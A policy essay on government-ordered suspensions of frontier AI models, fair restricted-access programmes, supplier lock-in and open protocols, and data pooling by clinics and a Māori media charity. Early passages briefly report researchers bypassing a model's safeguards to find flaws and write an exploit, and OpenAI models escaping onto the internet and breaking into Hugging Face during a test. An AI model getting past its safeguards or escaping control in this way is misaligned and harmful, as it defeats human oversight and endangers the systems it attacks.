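On June 12, three days after Fable 5 and Mythos 5 came out, Anthropic received a letter barring all foreign nationals from using them, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The ban applied inside and outside the United States and included Anthropic's own foreign staff. The company couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter.

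The government had learned that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable's safeguards and used the model to identify several software flaws. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic then tested weaker models and found that several, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws, and that all of them could produce the one exploit demonstration. By the measure of marginal risk, the bypass therefore added almost nothing to what attackers already had. Anthropic has an obvious interest in that conclusion. Anthropic also says the letter gave no details of the government's concern. Officials had earlier tried and failed to persuade the company to pause the launch, according to an Axios report cited in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*.

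On June 26 the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of American organisations. It lifted the controls on June 30 (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*), and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. The classifier also blocked more harmless requests during ordinary programming, so the settlement inconvenienced customers too.

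Meanwhile, two White House offices had asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a few approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first such request before a launch. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that there were around 20 partners and that the government approved each customer. OpenAI describes the arrangement more mildly, saying it had shared its partners' participation with the government. The company objected to making such a process the long-term default but went along with it to reach a general release sooner. The general release came 13 days later, after more testing by CAISI.

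Accounts differ on whether OpenAI needed permission. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), a source said the administration had given OpenAI its approval, but a White House official replied that release decisions "rest entirely with the companies". The official may be right legally. But the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that OpenAI had just seen what happened to a competitor. The government had recently taken that competitor's product off the market, which would give any request it made to OpenAI more weight.

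### An unpublished review framework

The administration finished the voluntary framework on August 1 and discussed it with invited companies three days later. According to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), the administration had no plan to publish it. Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that smaller and open-source developers were mostly absent from the talks, and that more than 25 organisations from left and right asked for the framework's release. It was still unpublished in October, when Conner asked who had seen it and whether it prevented developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

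Large labs can cope with this secrecy because they already have security teams, government contacts and systems for giving officials controlled access. A small company may not even know when the framework applies to it, as Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) points out. The reported exemption for open models reduces the problem for developers that publish their weights, but it does not help a small lab with a closed model.

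Secret selection could also be abused. The Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of the administration, imagines officials approving one political party as a trusted partner before an election and refusing the other. Nobody outside the process could detect this, which is a good reason to publish lists of partners, or at least statistics about them.

Eligibility rules, deadlines and the reasons for a refusal can be public, but the test questions may have to stay secret because a developer could train a model to hide its abilities on them. Anthropic wants strong regulation that applies equally to all frontier developers. Third Way's *Check Before Launch* calls for mandatory testing but describes CAISI's $15 million budget as too small even for a reliable voluntary system. Mandatory testing with too few testers would create a queue, and the largest companies would be best able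 to wait.

Labs can also restrict release without officials asking them to. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei announced on November 30 that Anthropic had paused general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. Selected partners might still get models that the public can't use, since the pause applies to general release. Anthropic could make the pause easier to trust by publishing the test its filters have to pass and reporting who gets new models in the meantime, including how much its own staff use them.

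### Research access and private modes

Researchers who only send questions to a model through an API see what an ordinary customer sees. A lab can give them more access by turning off the filters on their account, showing them the probability the model assigns to each possible next word, or letting them retrain a copy that stays on the lab's servers. It can also run their experiments on the model's internal calculations and return the results. Researchers apply with a plan, the lab checks it for risk, and both sign terms on security and publication.

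The lab usually chooses who gets this access, and may prefer people likely to praise it. A university committee or a foundation could select the projects instead. Good terms would give the lab a set period to fix problems, perhaps 60 days, after which researchers could publish whatever they had found. They would also stop the lab from ending access because it dislikes the results.

Before launching Fable 5, Anthropic had the US government, AISI and several private organisations attack its safeguards for thousands of hours in total. After the June restrictions, it promised government testers earlier access, help from its staff and a significant amount of compute. Other security researchers can report ways around the safeguards through a public programme. It is open to more people, but they have to test the finished product from outside.

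A private mode protects users from the provider itself. Zuckerberg wants personal agents to have a mode in which not even Meta can see people's information. Meta AI's policies in August let the company train on nearly every conversation, although it had recently added an incognito mode.

One way to build a mode that the provider can't read works like this:

1. The user's device encrypts the message so that only a sealed area of the server's chip can read it.
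2. Before sending anything, the device checks a signed certificate showing which software runs in that area.
3. Outside experts inspect the software and publish what they find.
4. The sealed area sends back an encrypted answer and deletes the message.

Users still have to trust the chip's maker and the inspectors, but they no longer depend on a promise not to look.

This protection conflicts with the safeguards on the strongest models. Anthropic required customers' Fable 5 data to be kept for 30 days so that it could study ways around its defences. A clinic that can't leave patients' notes on a supplier's servers for a month would have had to use another model. Classifiers could run inside the sealed area and block dangerous answers, but the lab couldn't examine a new attack afterwards or connect suspicious requests spread over several weeks. OpenAI says it is working with business customers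 on detection that protects privacy and on safety controls that customers run themselves. Until such methods work, labs will probably offer full privacy on their less dangerous models first.

### Safety or an advantage for incumbents?

There are good reasons to restrict a model such as Mythos 5. Its owner can close an account, and a head start lets defenders repair flaws before attackers find them. There is also a reason to begin with the largest technology companies, since a Microsoft update that repairs a flaw in Windows protects clinics that will never use Mythos. But no large company will check the booking system that a network of clinics built for itself. The June 2 order does ask officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get advanced security tools, including frontier models where appropriate.

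In July, during a test with their refusals turned down, OpenAI's models escaped onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems. The defenders' commercial models limited the abilities they needed to respond, according to *Examining Anthropic’s proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026), by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. The firm concludes that restricting defenders' tools adds almost no safety when the attacker is a state, an insider or a lab running such a test. That is plausible for those attackers, but the firm accepts that keeping weights private makes attacks more expensive for less capable criminals, who are probably a greater threat to a clinic. It favours tiers of access with real accountability, which would have served Hugging Face better than either a general release or a list of 20 partners.

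Early access can also be a commercial advantage when the model is useful for all kinds of work, as GPT-5.6 is. If the length of task AI can do doubles every 3.6 months, a 13-day head start lets partners use it for tasks about 9% longer than everyone else can. That advantage is small, but with a six-month head start the tasks would be more than three times as long. Short deadlines for widening access therefore matter more than the exact number of partners.

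Foreign users are in a weaker position than small American ones. The June order excluded them by nationality, and American organisations got Mythos 5 back first. To keep serving Americans under a similar order, a lab would have to collect proof of nationality from its users, which is hard to reconcile with private modes. War on the Rocks argues that unpredictable interruptions push companies and governments towards cheaper Chinese models. If so, the restrictions drive customers away from American labs without keeping comparable tools from foreign attackers for long.

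Removing the legal barriers wouldn't make access equal. Karryl Kim Sagun Trajano and Brendan Luyt, writing for the Lowy Institute, note that Southeast Asian countries differ greatly in electricity supply, internet connections and digital skills. A model may also work poorly in local languages, which is why Singapore developed its own SEA-LION models. Trajano and Luyt recall that Facebook once defended subsidised access in poorer countries as a benefit to users, while it gained new markets. A clinic in the region may find a free account less useful than a model that works well in its patients' language and that someone nearby can maintain.

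### A fairer restricted-access programme

Suppose a lab has a model that finds software flaws, and the 100 clinics want to use it on their booking system. A programme with the following rules would give them a fair chance:

1. **Eligibility.** Applicants must run or maintain the system they want to test, or have its owner's written permission. They name the people who will use the model and agree to keep records. The lab sets no minimum size or spending, and publishes any list of excluded countries with the legal reason for each.
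2. **Deadline.** The lab decides within ten working days, or within 24 hours if the applicant is under attack. If it misses the deadline, the case goes straight to the appeal panel. Automatic approval would be too dangerous.
3. **Appeal.** The lab gives written reasons for each refusal. Three people from outside its sales and product teams, at least one from another organisation, rule within 15 working days and can order the lab to grant access.
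4. **Withdrawal.** The lab can suspend an account at once if it sees signs of misuse, but has to show the panel its evidence within five days. In other cases, such as a change of policy, it gives 60 days' notice.
5. **Reporting.** Every quarter the lab publishes applications, approvals and waiting times by size and country, and counts separately the refusals that a government requested.

The invented first-year results below show why the programme's last rule matters. They combine all countries outside the United States for brevity.

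| Applicants | Applied | Approved | Approval rate | Typical wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large, American | 200 | 160 | 80% | 6 days |
| Small, American | 300 | 120 | 40% | 15 days |
| Large, elsewhere | 150 | 75 | 50% | 18 days |
| Small, elsewhere | 350 | 70 | 20% | 31 days |

Large American organisations sent 20% of the applications and got 38% of the approvals. This could be favouritism, or small applicants might more often lack anyone trained to use the model safely. The written reasons would help show which explanation is right. If most small applicants were rejected because they had no security specialist, the lab could let a shared security centre apply on behalf of many hospitals. The waits of 15 days or more are harder to excuse, because they exceed the lab's own deadline.

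Reviewing 1,000 applications fairly, at three hours each, would take only about two full-time staff a year. The risk of leaks is a greater concern. If each approved organisation had a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaking its access each year, the annual chance of at least one leak would be about 5% with 50 organisations and 63% with 1,000. A lab that admits more users should therefore limit what each can do, for example by letting the model work only on systems the applicant has proved it controls. The clinics could then test their booking system, and anyone who stole their password could attack little else with it.

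## Keeping the ability to change AI supplier

The owner of a closed model can raise its price, retire it or lose permission to offer it, as happened in June 2026. A customer that can move its work elsewhere within days has much less to fear from these events. The obstacles to moving are called lock-in, because they keep a customer with a supplier even after a better or cheaper one appears. Customers can reduce most of these obstacles themselves, but they have to start before they want to leave.

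### What ties a customer to a supplier

Staff often spend months adjusting their prompts to one model, adding a line whenever it makes a mistake. With another model, those lines may be unnecessary or may not work as intended. The prompts are easy to copy, but staff have to retest them and rewrite parts. A fine-tuned model is harder to replace. If the underlying model is closed, the supplier keeps the weights, so the customer has to train a new version elsewhere from its original examples.

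A company becomes tied to its supplier in other ways as it uses the model. Programmers connect the model to the company's calendar, records and billing software using the supplier's format. The assistant stores facts about its users, and the users learn what it does well and when to distrust it.

Contracts can also make it harder to change supplier. A cloud company may offer a discount to a customer that promises to spend a fixed amount over a year, and count purchases of AI models towards that amount. A customer that leaves early then pays for computing it doesn't use.

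Brookings' *From open internet to open intelligence* (2026) blames lock-in for the dominance of closed models, which it says have about 80% of usage and 96% of revenue. It says hundreds of applications faced costly migrations when OpenAI changed how programs accessed GPT-3.5. That shows how dependence can hurt customers, but lock-in only partly explains the market shares, because many customers pay more for closed models they think are better. The rapid growth of open models on OpenRouter also suggests that customers who already use a gateway can switch fairly easily.

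### What a switch costs and when it pays

In an invented example, a hospital group pays $80,000 a month for a closed model, and a rival's new model would do the same work for $50,000 a month. Preparation reduces the cost of switching from $150,000 to $30,000.

| What the hospital group has to do | Unprepared | Prepared |
|---|---|---|
| Rewrite and test prompts | $50,000 | $12,000 |
| Reconnect other software | $35,000 | $5,000 |
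| Fine-tune the new model | $25,000 | $6,000 |
| Move stored data and memory | $15,000 | $2,000 |
| Retrain staff | $15,000 | $4,000 |
| Pay two suppliers during the move | $10,000 | $1,000 |
| Total | $150,000 | $30,000 |

The time a switch takes to pay for itself is

payback in months = cost of switching ÷ monthly saving

If switching saves $30,000 a month, the unprepared group needs five months to recover its switching costs and the prepared group needs one. If the old supplier matches the new price after four months, each group has saved $120,000. After switching costs, the unprepared group has lost $30,000, while the prepared group is $90,000 ahead. Even if preparation cost $60,000, it would pay for itself on the first switch, and most of the work would still be useful for the next one.

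Smaller customers take longer to recover the cost of switching. The network of 100 clinics would save about $15,000 a month by moving from GPT-5.6 Sol to a hosted open model, so it would need ten months to recover a switching cost of $150,000.

Preparation also helps a customer that never leaves. Spread over a year, moving would cost the unprepared group $12,500 a month, so the old supplier can keep it by cutting its bill to about $62,500 a month. To keep the prepared group, the supplier has to cut the bill to about $52,500 a month.

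We can use the same numbers to see why customers accept contracts that tie them more closely to a supplier. Suppose the supplier offers 20% off for a one-year commitment, which brings the year's bill to $768,000. The prepared group would lose money by signing only if the cheaper rival appeared within about four and a half months. For the unprepared group, the rival would have to appear within about three weeks, so that group would probably be right to sign.

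### Six steps before leaving

1. Keep a test set and logs. The test set that the clinics built to choose an open model would also let them compare suppliers. The hospital group should store its prompts, the model's answers and the staff's corrections in its own systems, with a note of why someone added each instruction. Patients' details in these logs need the same protection as any other medical record.
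2. Use open protocols for connections to other software, so that the connections work with more than one model.
3. Hold data in a form that other programs can read. The original examples matter most for a fine-tuned model, and facts about users belong in the group's own database, which can pass them to whichever model it uses.
4. Send every request through one replaceable layer, such as a small program of the group's own or a gateway. Programmers then change the supplier in one place instead of in 40 applications.
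5. Negotiate the exit while the supplier still wants the sale. Useful terms include six months' notice before a model is retired, a full export of data, and a minimum spend that ends if the supplier withdraws the model. A single clinic can't negotiate much of this, but it can pay monthly and refuse long commitments.
6. Rehearse. After a trial on copies of real work, the group could send 5% of its live requests to a second supplier all year, then move everything for one day. Both suppliers would need approval to handle patients' data.

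The last step is the easiest to neglect, but without it the others are hard to trust. For example, a backup account may have a usage limit far below the group's needs, which nobody will notice until the main supplier fails.

### What the open protocols make portable

The best-known protocol for the second step is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024 to connect AI applications to other software. A hospital's booking system, for example, runs a small MCP server that lists what it can do, such as finding a free appointment. The AI application gives the model this list. When the model outputs a request for an appointment, the application sends it to the server and returns the result to the model.

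Connecting three AI applications to 20 systems could take 60 separate connectors without a shared protocol. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) reduces this to 23 pieces of software, 20 servers and three clients, and the servers don't have to change when the model is replaced.

Agent2Agent (A2A) instead connects agents to each other. A2A Protocol's *A New Chapter for A2A* (2026) explains that each agent publishes an "agent card" describing its abilities and how to contact it, and other agents can then give it tasks. More than 150 organisations back the protocol, and Google, Amazon and Microsoft have built it into their clouds.

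Open Responses standardises the request to the model itself. Anthropic's API puts a prompt in a field named "messages", while Google's uses "contents" and "parts", so a program that supports both needs separate code for each. With the shared format, the programmer changes only the address and the name of the model to switch supplier. Jones, a vice president of the foundation that hosts the format, shows this with short examples in *What Open Responses changes for AI developers*.

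| Protocol | What it helps a customer keep | What the customer still has to redo |
|---|---|---|
| MCP | Connections to tools and data | Check that the new model chooses and uses the tools correctly |
| A2A | Links between agents from different makers | Check the quality and security of each new agent |
| Open Responses | Code that sends requests and reads answers | Test prompts, and replace features only one supplier offers |
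| Agent Skills | Written instructions and scripts for particular tasks | Test whether the new model follows them |

None of these makes two models behave alike. Open Responses also lets suppliers add features of their own, such as a hosted search tool. Programs that don't need such a feature can ignore it, but a program that depends on one is again tied to that feature's supplier.

The format is also based on OpenAI's API, and the services Jones describes reach Claude and Gemini through intermediaries that translate each request, which can lose features. According to *OpenAI가 AAIF에 기증한 Open Responses* (2026), a Korean summary, Databricks' version does not support a field that refers back to an earlier answer. An application that relied on that field to continue a conversation would have to store the conversation and send it again.

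Open protocols also change. The Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP 2026 Spec Changes* describes the July 2026 version of MCP as a break with the earlier standard, especially for large deployments. Customers should therefore budget for updates even if they keep the same model.

### Who governs the protocols

All four protocols now belong to the Agentic AI Foundation, which the Linux Foundation set up in December 2025. The Agentic AI Foundation started with three projects and had ten by October 2026, when it announced that it was adding Open Responses from OpenAI and Agent Skills from Anthropic (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026). By its own count, it also had 305 member organisations.

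Members don't have equal influence. The Stack reports that eight companies, including Amazon's cloud business, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, each paid $350,000 for a seat on the governing board and full voting rights. Gold members pay $200,000 and can nominate someone for a shared seat. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Governing Board* lists eight people, including a chair from Amazon, a treasurer from Google and a gold members' representative from Shopify.

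The board controls the budget and admits new projects, but each project, including MCP, decides its own technical direction (Model Context Protocol, 2025). MCP's maintainers therefore have most of the control over it. Under MCP's rules, maintainer seats belong to individuals, not their employers. Two Lead Maintainers can veto any decision and can appoint and remove the Core Maintainers. Only the Lead Maintainers can propose changes to these rules, and both two-thirds of the Core Maintainers and a Linux Foundation company must then approve them.

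Both Lead Maintainers work at Anthropic. David Soria Parra helped create MCP, and Den Delimarsky joined him in the role in April, according to Model Context Protocol (2026). An Amazon engineer became a Core Maintainer in the same announcement. Another Core Maintainer, Nick Cooper, works at OpenAI and sits on the foundation's board.

The Linux Foundation told The Stack that no single member can set the direction alone, because maintainers make the technical decisions and the foundation holds the trademarks. This is a good answer to worries about the board, but it is less reassuring for MCP, because two employees of one company have the final say over a standard that the company's rivals use.

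The Lead Maintainers' power is limited because MCP's licence lets anyone copy the specification and continue it separately, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft are large enough to make a rival version succeed. The more likely problem is that the Lead Maintainers, without any bad intent, prioritise changes that Anthropic's products need. Requiring the two Lead Maintainers to work for different employers would reduce that risk. The foundation's other members could press for this rule, but under the present rules only the Lead Maintainers could propose it.

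### What chatbot users can take with them

People who use a chatbot directly have their past conversations to move, along with the profile the chatbot has built from them. *How to Divorce Your Chatbot* (Tech and Social Cohesion, 2026) reports that most large chatbots let users download their conversations, and that Google and Meta accept chat files from other services. Gemini can import these as ZIP files, along with summaries written by the old chatbot, according to Google's *ICYMI* (2026).

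The exports are incomplete. According to MemoryPlugin, which sells a tool for storing chatbot memories, ChatGPT's export contains conversations but not saved memories, which users have to copy separately. *Liquifying Your AI Conversations*, a paper on building a transfer tool, reports that Google exports Gemini chats as pairs of prompts and answers instead of whole conversations.

Claude imports a profile in a simpler way. Anthropic gives users a prompt to paste into their old chatbot, which then lists what it has stored about them. This needs no cooperation from the other company, but the old chatbot may leave things out or make things up, so users should read the list before they give it to Claude.

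*A turning point for AI portability* (March 2026), from DTI, a non-profit that works on moving data between services, concluded that "we aren't there yet." Companies are improving imports because every import may bring a new customer, but they have little reason to improve exports.

Moving everything can also be unwise, because the new company's rules then apply to it, including its rules on using data for training. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, built a free tool, Selective Memory, to help people choose what to move. It reads a file exported from ChatGPT or Claude and uses keywords and patterns to flag conversations that may be sensitive, such as those about health or money. The user decides what to keep or black out, and nothing leaves their device during the process.

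The tool requires some technical skill, and users have to review conversations one at a time. Its categories may also miss details that are dangerous locally, such as a person's ethnicity or attendance at a protest. In a conflict zone, the exported file is a risk if soldiers at a checkpoint search the phone that holds it.

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab proposes a more permanent solution, a Human Context Protocol, under which people would hold what AI tools remember about them and share parts of it with each tool. They could then change chatbots without exporting anything. But the large companies would have to agree to read from a memory they don't control, and having a detailed profile of each user is one of their best ways to keep users.

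### When the gateway becomes the gatekeeper

A gateway such as OpenRouter makes it easy to change models, but the customer then depends on the gateway. In August 2026 the payments company Stripe agreed to buy OpenRouter, for over $7 billion according to *Stripe clinches over $7 billion deal to buy AI firm OpenRouter* (Fortune, 2026), or a reported $8 billion according to *Stripe agrees to acquire OpenRouter for $8 billion* (Albergotti, 2026). Investors had valued OpenRouter at $1.3 billion months earlier.

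OpenRouter (2026) said it was handling more than 10 trillion tokens a day for over 10 million developers and companies. It promised to treat every model equally and to base routing only on what is best for users, whatever its parent company wants. To test this promise, customers can check prices and which host answered a request, but they would find it much harder to detect a small bias in the automatic choice between two similar models.

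Stripe has less reason than an AI developer to favour one model. Stanciuc (2026), in *Stripe reportedly acquires OpenRouter, the AI model router, for over $7bn*, interprets the deal as a bet that the lasting money in AI is in metering and billing. Albergotti expects routing to become a cheap commodity, and thinks OpenRouter can rely less on its margin on each request under Stripe. Low fees would be good for customers now, but smaller gateways without a rich owner might not survive them. If they closed, OpenRouter's customers would have fewer alternatives when fees rose.

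A customer can avoid much of this risk by keeping its own accounts with two suppliers and testing a direct connection to each. It can also run its own gateway. Agentic AI Foundation's *Projects* lists two open-source gateways, Agent Router and agentgateway. Maintaining one may be too much work for a clinic but is reasonable for the hospital group.

### Two suppliers, one cloud

Switching between suppliers doesn't help if the same fault stops both. A supplier that is unavailable 1% of the time is down for about 88 hours a year. If two such suppliers fail independently, both are down together 0.01% of the time, or less than an hour a year. But if half of each supplier's downtime comes from a cloud provider they share, both are down together for about 44 hours a year.

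Different AI suppliers could realistically depend on the same cloud, because three companies control roughly two-thirds of the world's cloud computing, according to Brookings. The hospital group should ask each supplier which cloud and region serve its account, since a developer may use several. A gateway on the same cloud adds to the problem. For work that can't stop, a small open model on the group's own hardware is a useful fallback, even if its answers are worse.

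### What happened to the open internet

Supporters of open AI often compare it with the early internet, as Konwinski does. Many of today's largest companies started by building on the internet's open standards. Brookings argues that these companies benefited from openness and then denied others the same opportunity. They built closed services on top of the open standards, and those services became harder to leave.

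The web's standards stayed open, so people who leave a social network can still publish on the web. But those standards didn't cover the connections inside the service, and people stayed because they couldn't take their friends or followers with them.

AI could develop in the same way. Every booking tool might use MCP, but an assistant with a billion users might recommend only some of them. A tool left out would work perfectly but get few customers. The assistant's memory of its users would be another closed part, since MCP doesn't require a company to share it.

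A business that owns its domain name can change email provider without changing its address, while a person whose address belongs to the provider has to tell everyone about a new one. Both use the same open standards, but the business also owns the address that other people use to reach it. The equivalent for a company that uses AI is to own its test set, logs and memory as well as using open protocols.

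That protects a customer, but it doesn't stop a dominant company from expanding into the next layer. Stopping AT&T, the American telephone monopoly, took a legal settlement in 1956. The company had invented an answering machine and then withheld it for fear of harming its business, as Corrigan recounts. The settlement barred AT&T from industries outside telecommunications and forced it to license its patents free of charge. Economists later found that follow-on innovation in other fields rose by 15%.

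The internet's standards had no such barrier, and MCP and Open Responses don't either. Large customers can impose a weak version by contract, for example by refusing to use a gateway whose owner also sells models. But a company with a billion users of its own could do without their business.

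## Pooling data and bargaining as a group

An AI company with a billion users may not need any particular customer, but it may need data that only a particular group has. Hospitals know which treatments worked for their patients, for example, and farmers know how each field coped with a dry summer. If the members of a group sell separately, the company can play them off against one another. They can instead appoint a data intermediary, an organisation that holds the data for all of them and bargains over its use.

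In *Three Pathways to Distributed Power in the AI Economy*, Prewitt (2025) explains why data might give such groups power. A company with enough money can buy compute, so he expects compute to concentrate power. But money can't always buy new data, because the holders may refuse to sell it or nobody may have collected it yet. A group that has such data can bargain with the leading AI companies. It can also train an open-weight model on the data and compete with the best closed models in its own field, even if its model is worse at everything else.

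### Three pathways

Prewitt compares AI with earlier technologies. Living standards fell for decades in industrialising countries, partly because workers had become easier to replace. He describes three ways people have regained power after such changes.

| Pathway | Earlier example | Version for AI | Why Prewitt thinks it isn't enough alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technological | Personal computers became cheap | Open models stay close to the best closed ones | Closed models may pull ahead as new public data runs short, and open release has safety risks |
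| Political | Laws on speech and copyright limited the owners of printing presses | Public AI and regulation | Countries without leading models may lack leverage, and those with them may stop answering to their citizens |
| Social | Unions bargained with factory owners | Groups bargain with their data | Specialised data probably won't produce the best general model |

One proposal is to combine data pooling with open models and government support. If open models stay competitive, a group that pools its data can credibly threaten to build its own model instead of selling the data. Governments can help by giving data intermediaries a clear legal form. A group with unusual data can also make an open model better than closed ones at a particular job.

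### What pooling is worth to the clinics

Suppose an AI company would gain $10 million from the records of all 100 clinics, and $9.95 million from the records of any 99. If each clinic expects the others to sell, the company loses only $50,000 when one refuses, so it will pay that clinic at most $50,000. If all 100 refuse together, the company loses the full $10 million. If buyer and seller split the gain evenly, each clinic gets $25,000 by bargaining alone and $50,000 as part of the group.

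A simple curve fits these numbers:

value of the records of n clinics = $1 million × √n

The curve flattens because the hundredth clinic's records mostly repeat what a model has learned from the others, so a single clinic has little power. The same curve makes the group fragile, because one clinic's records are worth $1 million to a company that has none. The company could offer one clinic $200,000 to sell early, four times its share of the group's price. The other 99 could then withhold only $9 million worth of records, for which the company would pay $4.5 million. It would spend $4.7 million in total instead of $5 million.

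| Clinics that sell separately | Value the company then has | Value the others can still withhold |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | $10 million |
| 1 | $1 million | $9 million |
| 10 | $3.2 million | $6.8 million |
| 25 | $5 million | $5 million |
| 50 | $7.1 million | $2.9 million |

If a quarter of the clinics defect, the rest lose half their bargaining power. The clinics should therefore sign a binding agreement before anyone talks to a buyer, with a penalty for defecting that is larger than any bribe the buyer is likely to offer.

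Synthetic data, which a model generates to imitate real records, can weaken the group even if nobody defects. Suppose the company can spend $1 million on synthetic records and gain $8 million from them. It would net $7 million without a deal, so it would pay at most $3 million for the real records. An even split would then bring each clinic $15,000. Synthetic records are probably least useful for rare cases and for what happened to patients after treatment, so the clinics could benefit from collecting more data on both.

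### From records to an agreement

The clinics should first find out what they have that others lack. Ordinary referral letters are probably common, but AI drafts with doctors' corrections, linked to what later happened to each patient, may be much rarer. To measure how much these records help, the clinics could fine-tune an open model on records from 10 clinics, then 25, then 50, and compare each version with the best closed model. If the scores stop rising at 25, a buyer needs only a quarter of the clinics, and the group has less bargaining power than its size suggests. Prewitt also wants groups to create new data, since people may accept more detailed recording if they trust whoever keeps the data.

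The clinics then need legal authority to sell the data. In the United States, a clinic generally needs a patient's written permission to sell records that identify that patient. The clinic's contract with its software supplier may give the supplier rights over the data. Clinics that compete for patients also need advice on competition law, because rivals can break that law by agreeing on a price.

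The group also has to choose who makes its decisions. In a data trust, a trustee has a legal duty to act in the interests of the people the data describes, but members may be able to influence the trust only by leaving. In a data cooperative, members vote on the rules and share the proceeds. Garrido-Merchán considers cooperatives strong on shared decisions but weak at checking what their members do, and says they usually lack compute.

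Prewitt thinks an intermediary must sometimes override individual members, as a union does. That is reasonable for clinics that have signed an agreement, but much harder to justify for patients. The group can let patients opt out at little cost. If the data's value follows the curve above, losing 5% of patients would reduce it by only about 2.5%, or $250,000. A patient who opts out also gives the buyer no data, unlike a clinic that sells separately.

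Removing names doesn't fully protect patients, because a rare disease and a postcode may be enough to identify someone. With federated learning, the approach behind Project Tapestry, the records could stay in each clinic. Alternatively, the buyer could train its model on a server that the clinics control and take away only the finished weights. Before the weights leave, the clinics should try to extract patients' details from the model, in case it has memorised any.

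Selling a licence to their records would bring the clinics money sooner than building a model, but the buyer would keep whatever its model learns. The computing for the clinics' own model could be cheap. Renting 64 H100 chips for a week would cost about $29,000 at October's price of $2.74 per chip per hour, though preparing the records and maintaining the model would cost far more. The clinics could both sell a licence and build a model, but the licence should then bar the buyer from using the records to make a competing product.

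Finally, the clinics need a way to enforce the terms. They can't take back what a model has learned, but their contract could allow audits and set a fixed payment for each breach. They could also plant a few invented patients in the records, which would help trace a leaked copy. Delivering new records every three months may protect them better than any of these, because they can stop if the buyer breaks the agreement.

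### Te Hiku Media's speech data

Te Hiku Media, a charity that runs a radio station in the far north of New Zealand, chose to build its own models. It belongs to five tribes of the Māori, the country's Indigenous people, and has recorded speakers of their language since 1990. When it also asked the public to read phrases aloud, more than 2,500 people signed up in ten days and provided over 300 hours of labelled speech, according to NVIDIA's *Māori Speech AI Model Helps Preserve and Promote New Zealand Indigenous Language*. The Spinoff, a New Zealand magazine, reports that contributors keep ownership of their recordings.

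Te Hiku's main model turns speech into text. The usual measure of its accuracy is

word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + extra words) ÷ words in the correct transcript

*Solving Failure Modes in the Creation of Trustworthy Language Technologies* (Leoni, Steven and colleagues, 2024) reports that the error rate of Te Hiku's model fell from 27% to 10% as Te Hiku improved its design and increased its training data from about 400 to 5,000 hours. *Fit for our purpose, not yours* (Duncan, Leoni and colleagues) reports that the model has 120 million weights, compared with 1.55 billion in recent versions of OpenAI's speech model, Whisper.

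The people who know the language can also stop a release. Speakers in Te Hiku's region often pronounce "wh" as "h". One new version of the model had a lower error rate but started to misspell words with this sound, turning "whakamua" (forward) into "haka mua", which makes no sense. Te Hiku's language specialists held the model back until the engineers had fixed the problem, partly by adding about 90 hours of speech with more regional variety. An ordinary developer might have released it because the average score had improved.

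The engineers also added more than 500 hours of synthetic speech that switches between Māori and English. A large company could use the same technique to make up for a shortage of real recordings, which would reduce Te Hiku's bargaining power.

OpenAI didn't need to bargain to train the first version of Whisper. The Japan Times (2023) reported that the company used 680,000 hours of audio from the web, including 1,381 hours of Māori. The Māori audio was more than four times as much as Te Hiku collected in its ten-day campaign. Te Hiku couldn't prevent this by keeping its own recordings closed, but doing so left it with carefully checked material that others lacked.

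Te Hiku's chief executive said its tools were 92% accurate and better than those of the large technology companies, according to RNZ's *Media collaboration to develop Māori language tools* (2024). He isn't a neutral judge, and Te Hiku measures its progress with a test it designed itself. But it had good reason to design one, because Duncan and colleagues found that a widely used public test had recordings from apparently only four Māori speakers, two of whom pronounced the language poorly.

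Anyone who wants to connect software to Te Hiku's tools has to sign an agreement. Among other things, it forbids surveillance, mining Māori data and building collections of Māori text or speech (Kukutai, 2024, *How Indigenous communities in New Zealand are protecting their data*). But a contract binds only those who sign it, and New Zealand's privacy law doesn't recognise collective rights. The agreement therefore offers no protection against a company that copies Māori speech from the web.

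The same approach has helped Te Hiku obtain data from others. RNZ, New Zealand's public broadcaster, let Te Hiku train its tools on old Māori recordings. This was the first time RNZ had opened its archive for AI development. They agreed that nobody would make money from access to the recordings, that RNZ would supply only material it had already broadcast, and that a review would check how well the tools handled dialects and old names. Because of the first condition, a company offering more money might not have got the recordings.

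These terms also make it harder for Te Hiku to support itself by selling data. The New Zealand government invested $13 million in Te Hiku's language platform, according to Scoop's *Te Hiku Media awarded $13 million for language platform*. The funding covers seven years from 2020, or about $1.9 million a year. Te Hiku has shown that a community can build a useful model and keep control of it, but it has not yet shown that a community can do this without public money.

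### Milk records and song royalties

American dairy farmers have pooled data since the early 1900s. Local associations test the milk of each member's cows, and a national programme combines the results to estimate which bulls will have the most productive daughters. The programme has covered about four million cows in recent years, somewhat less than half of the national herd. Milk production per cow has more than quadrupled since 1950, and geneticists attribute roughly half of the increase to breeding.

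Reports on their own cows, as well as better bulls, give farmers a reason to keep contributing data. Farmers also had help from the Department of Agriculture, which ran the national calculations for decades before a council of farming and breeding organisations took over in 2013. The clinics could copy the reports by sending each member a monthly comparison of its AI's mistakes with those of the other members, which would make the group useful even before it sold anything.

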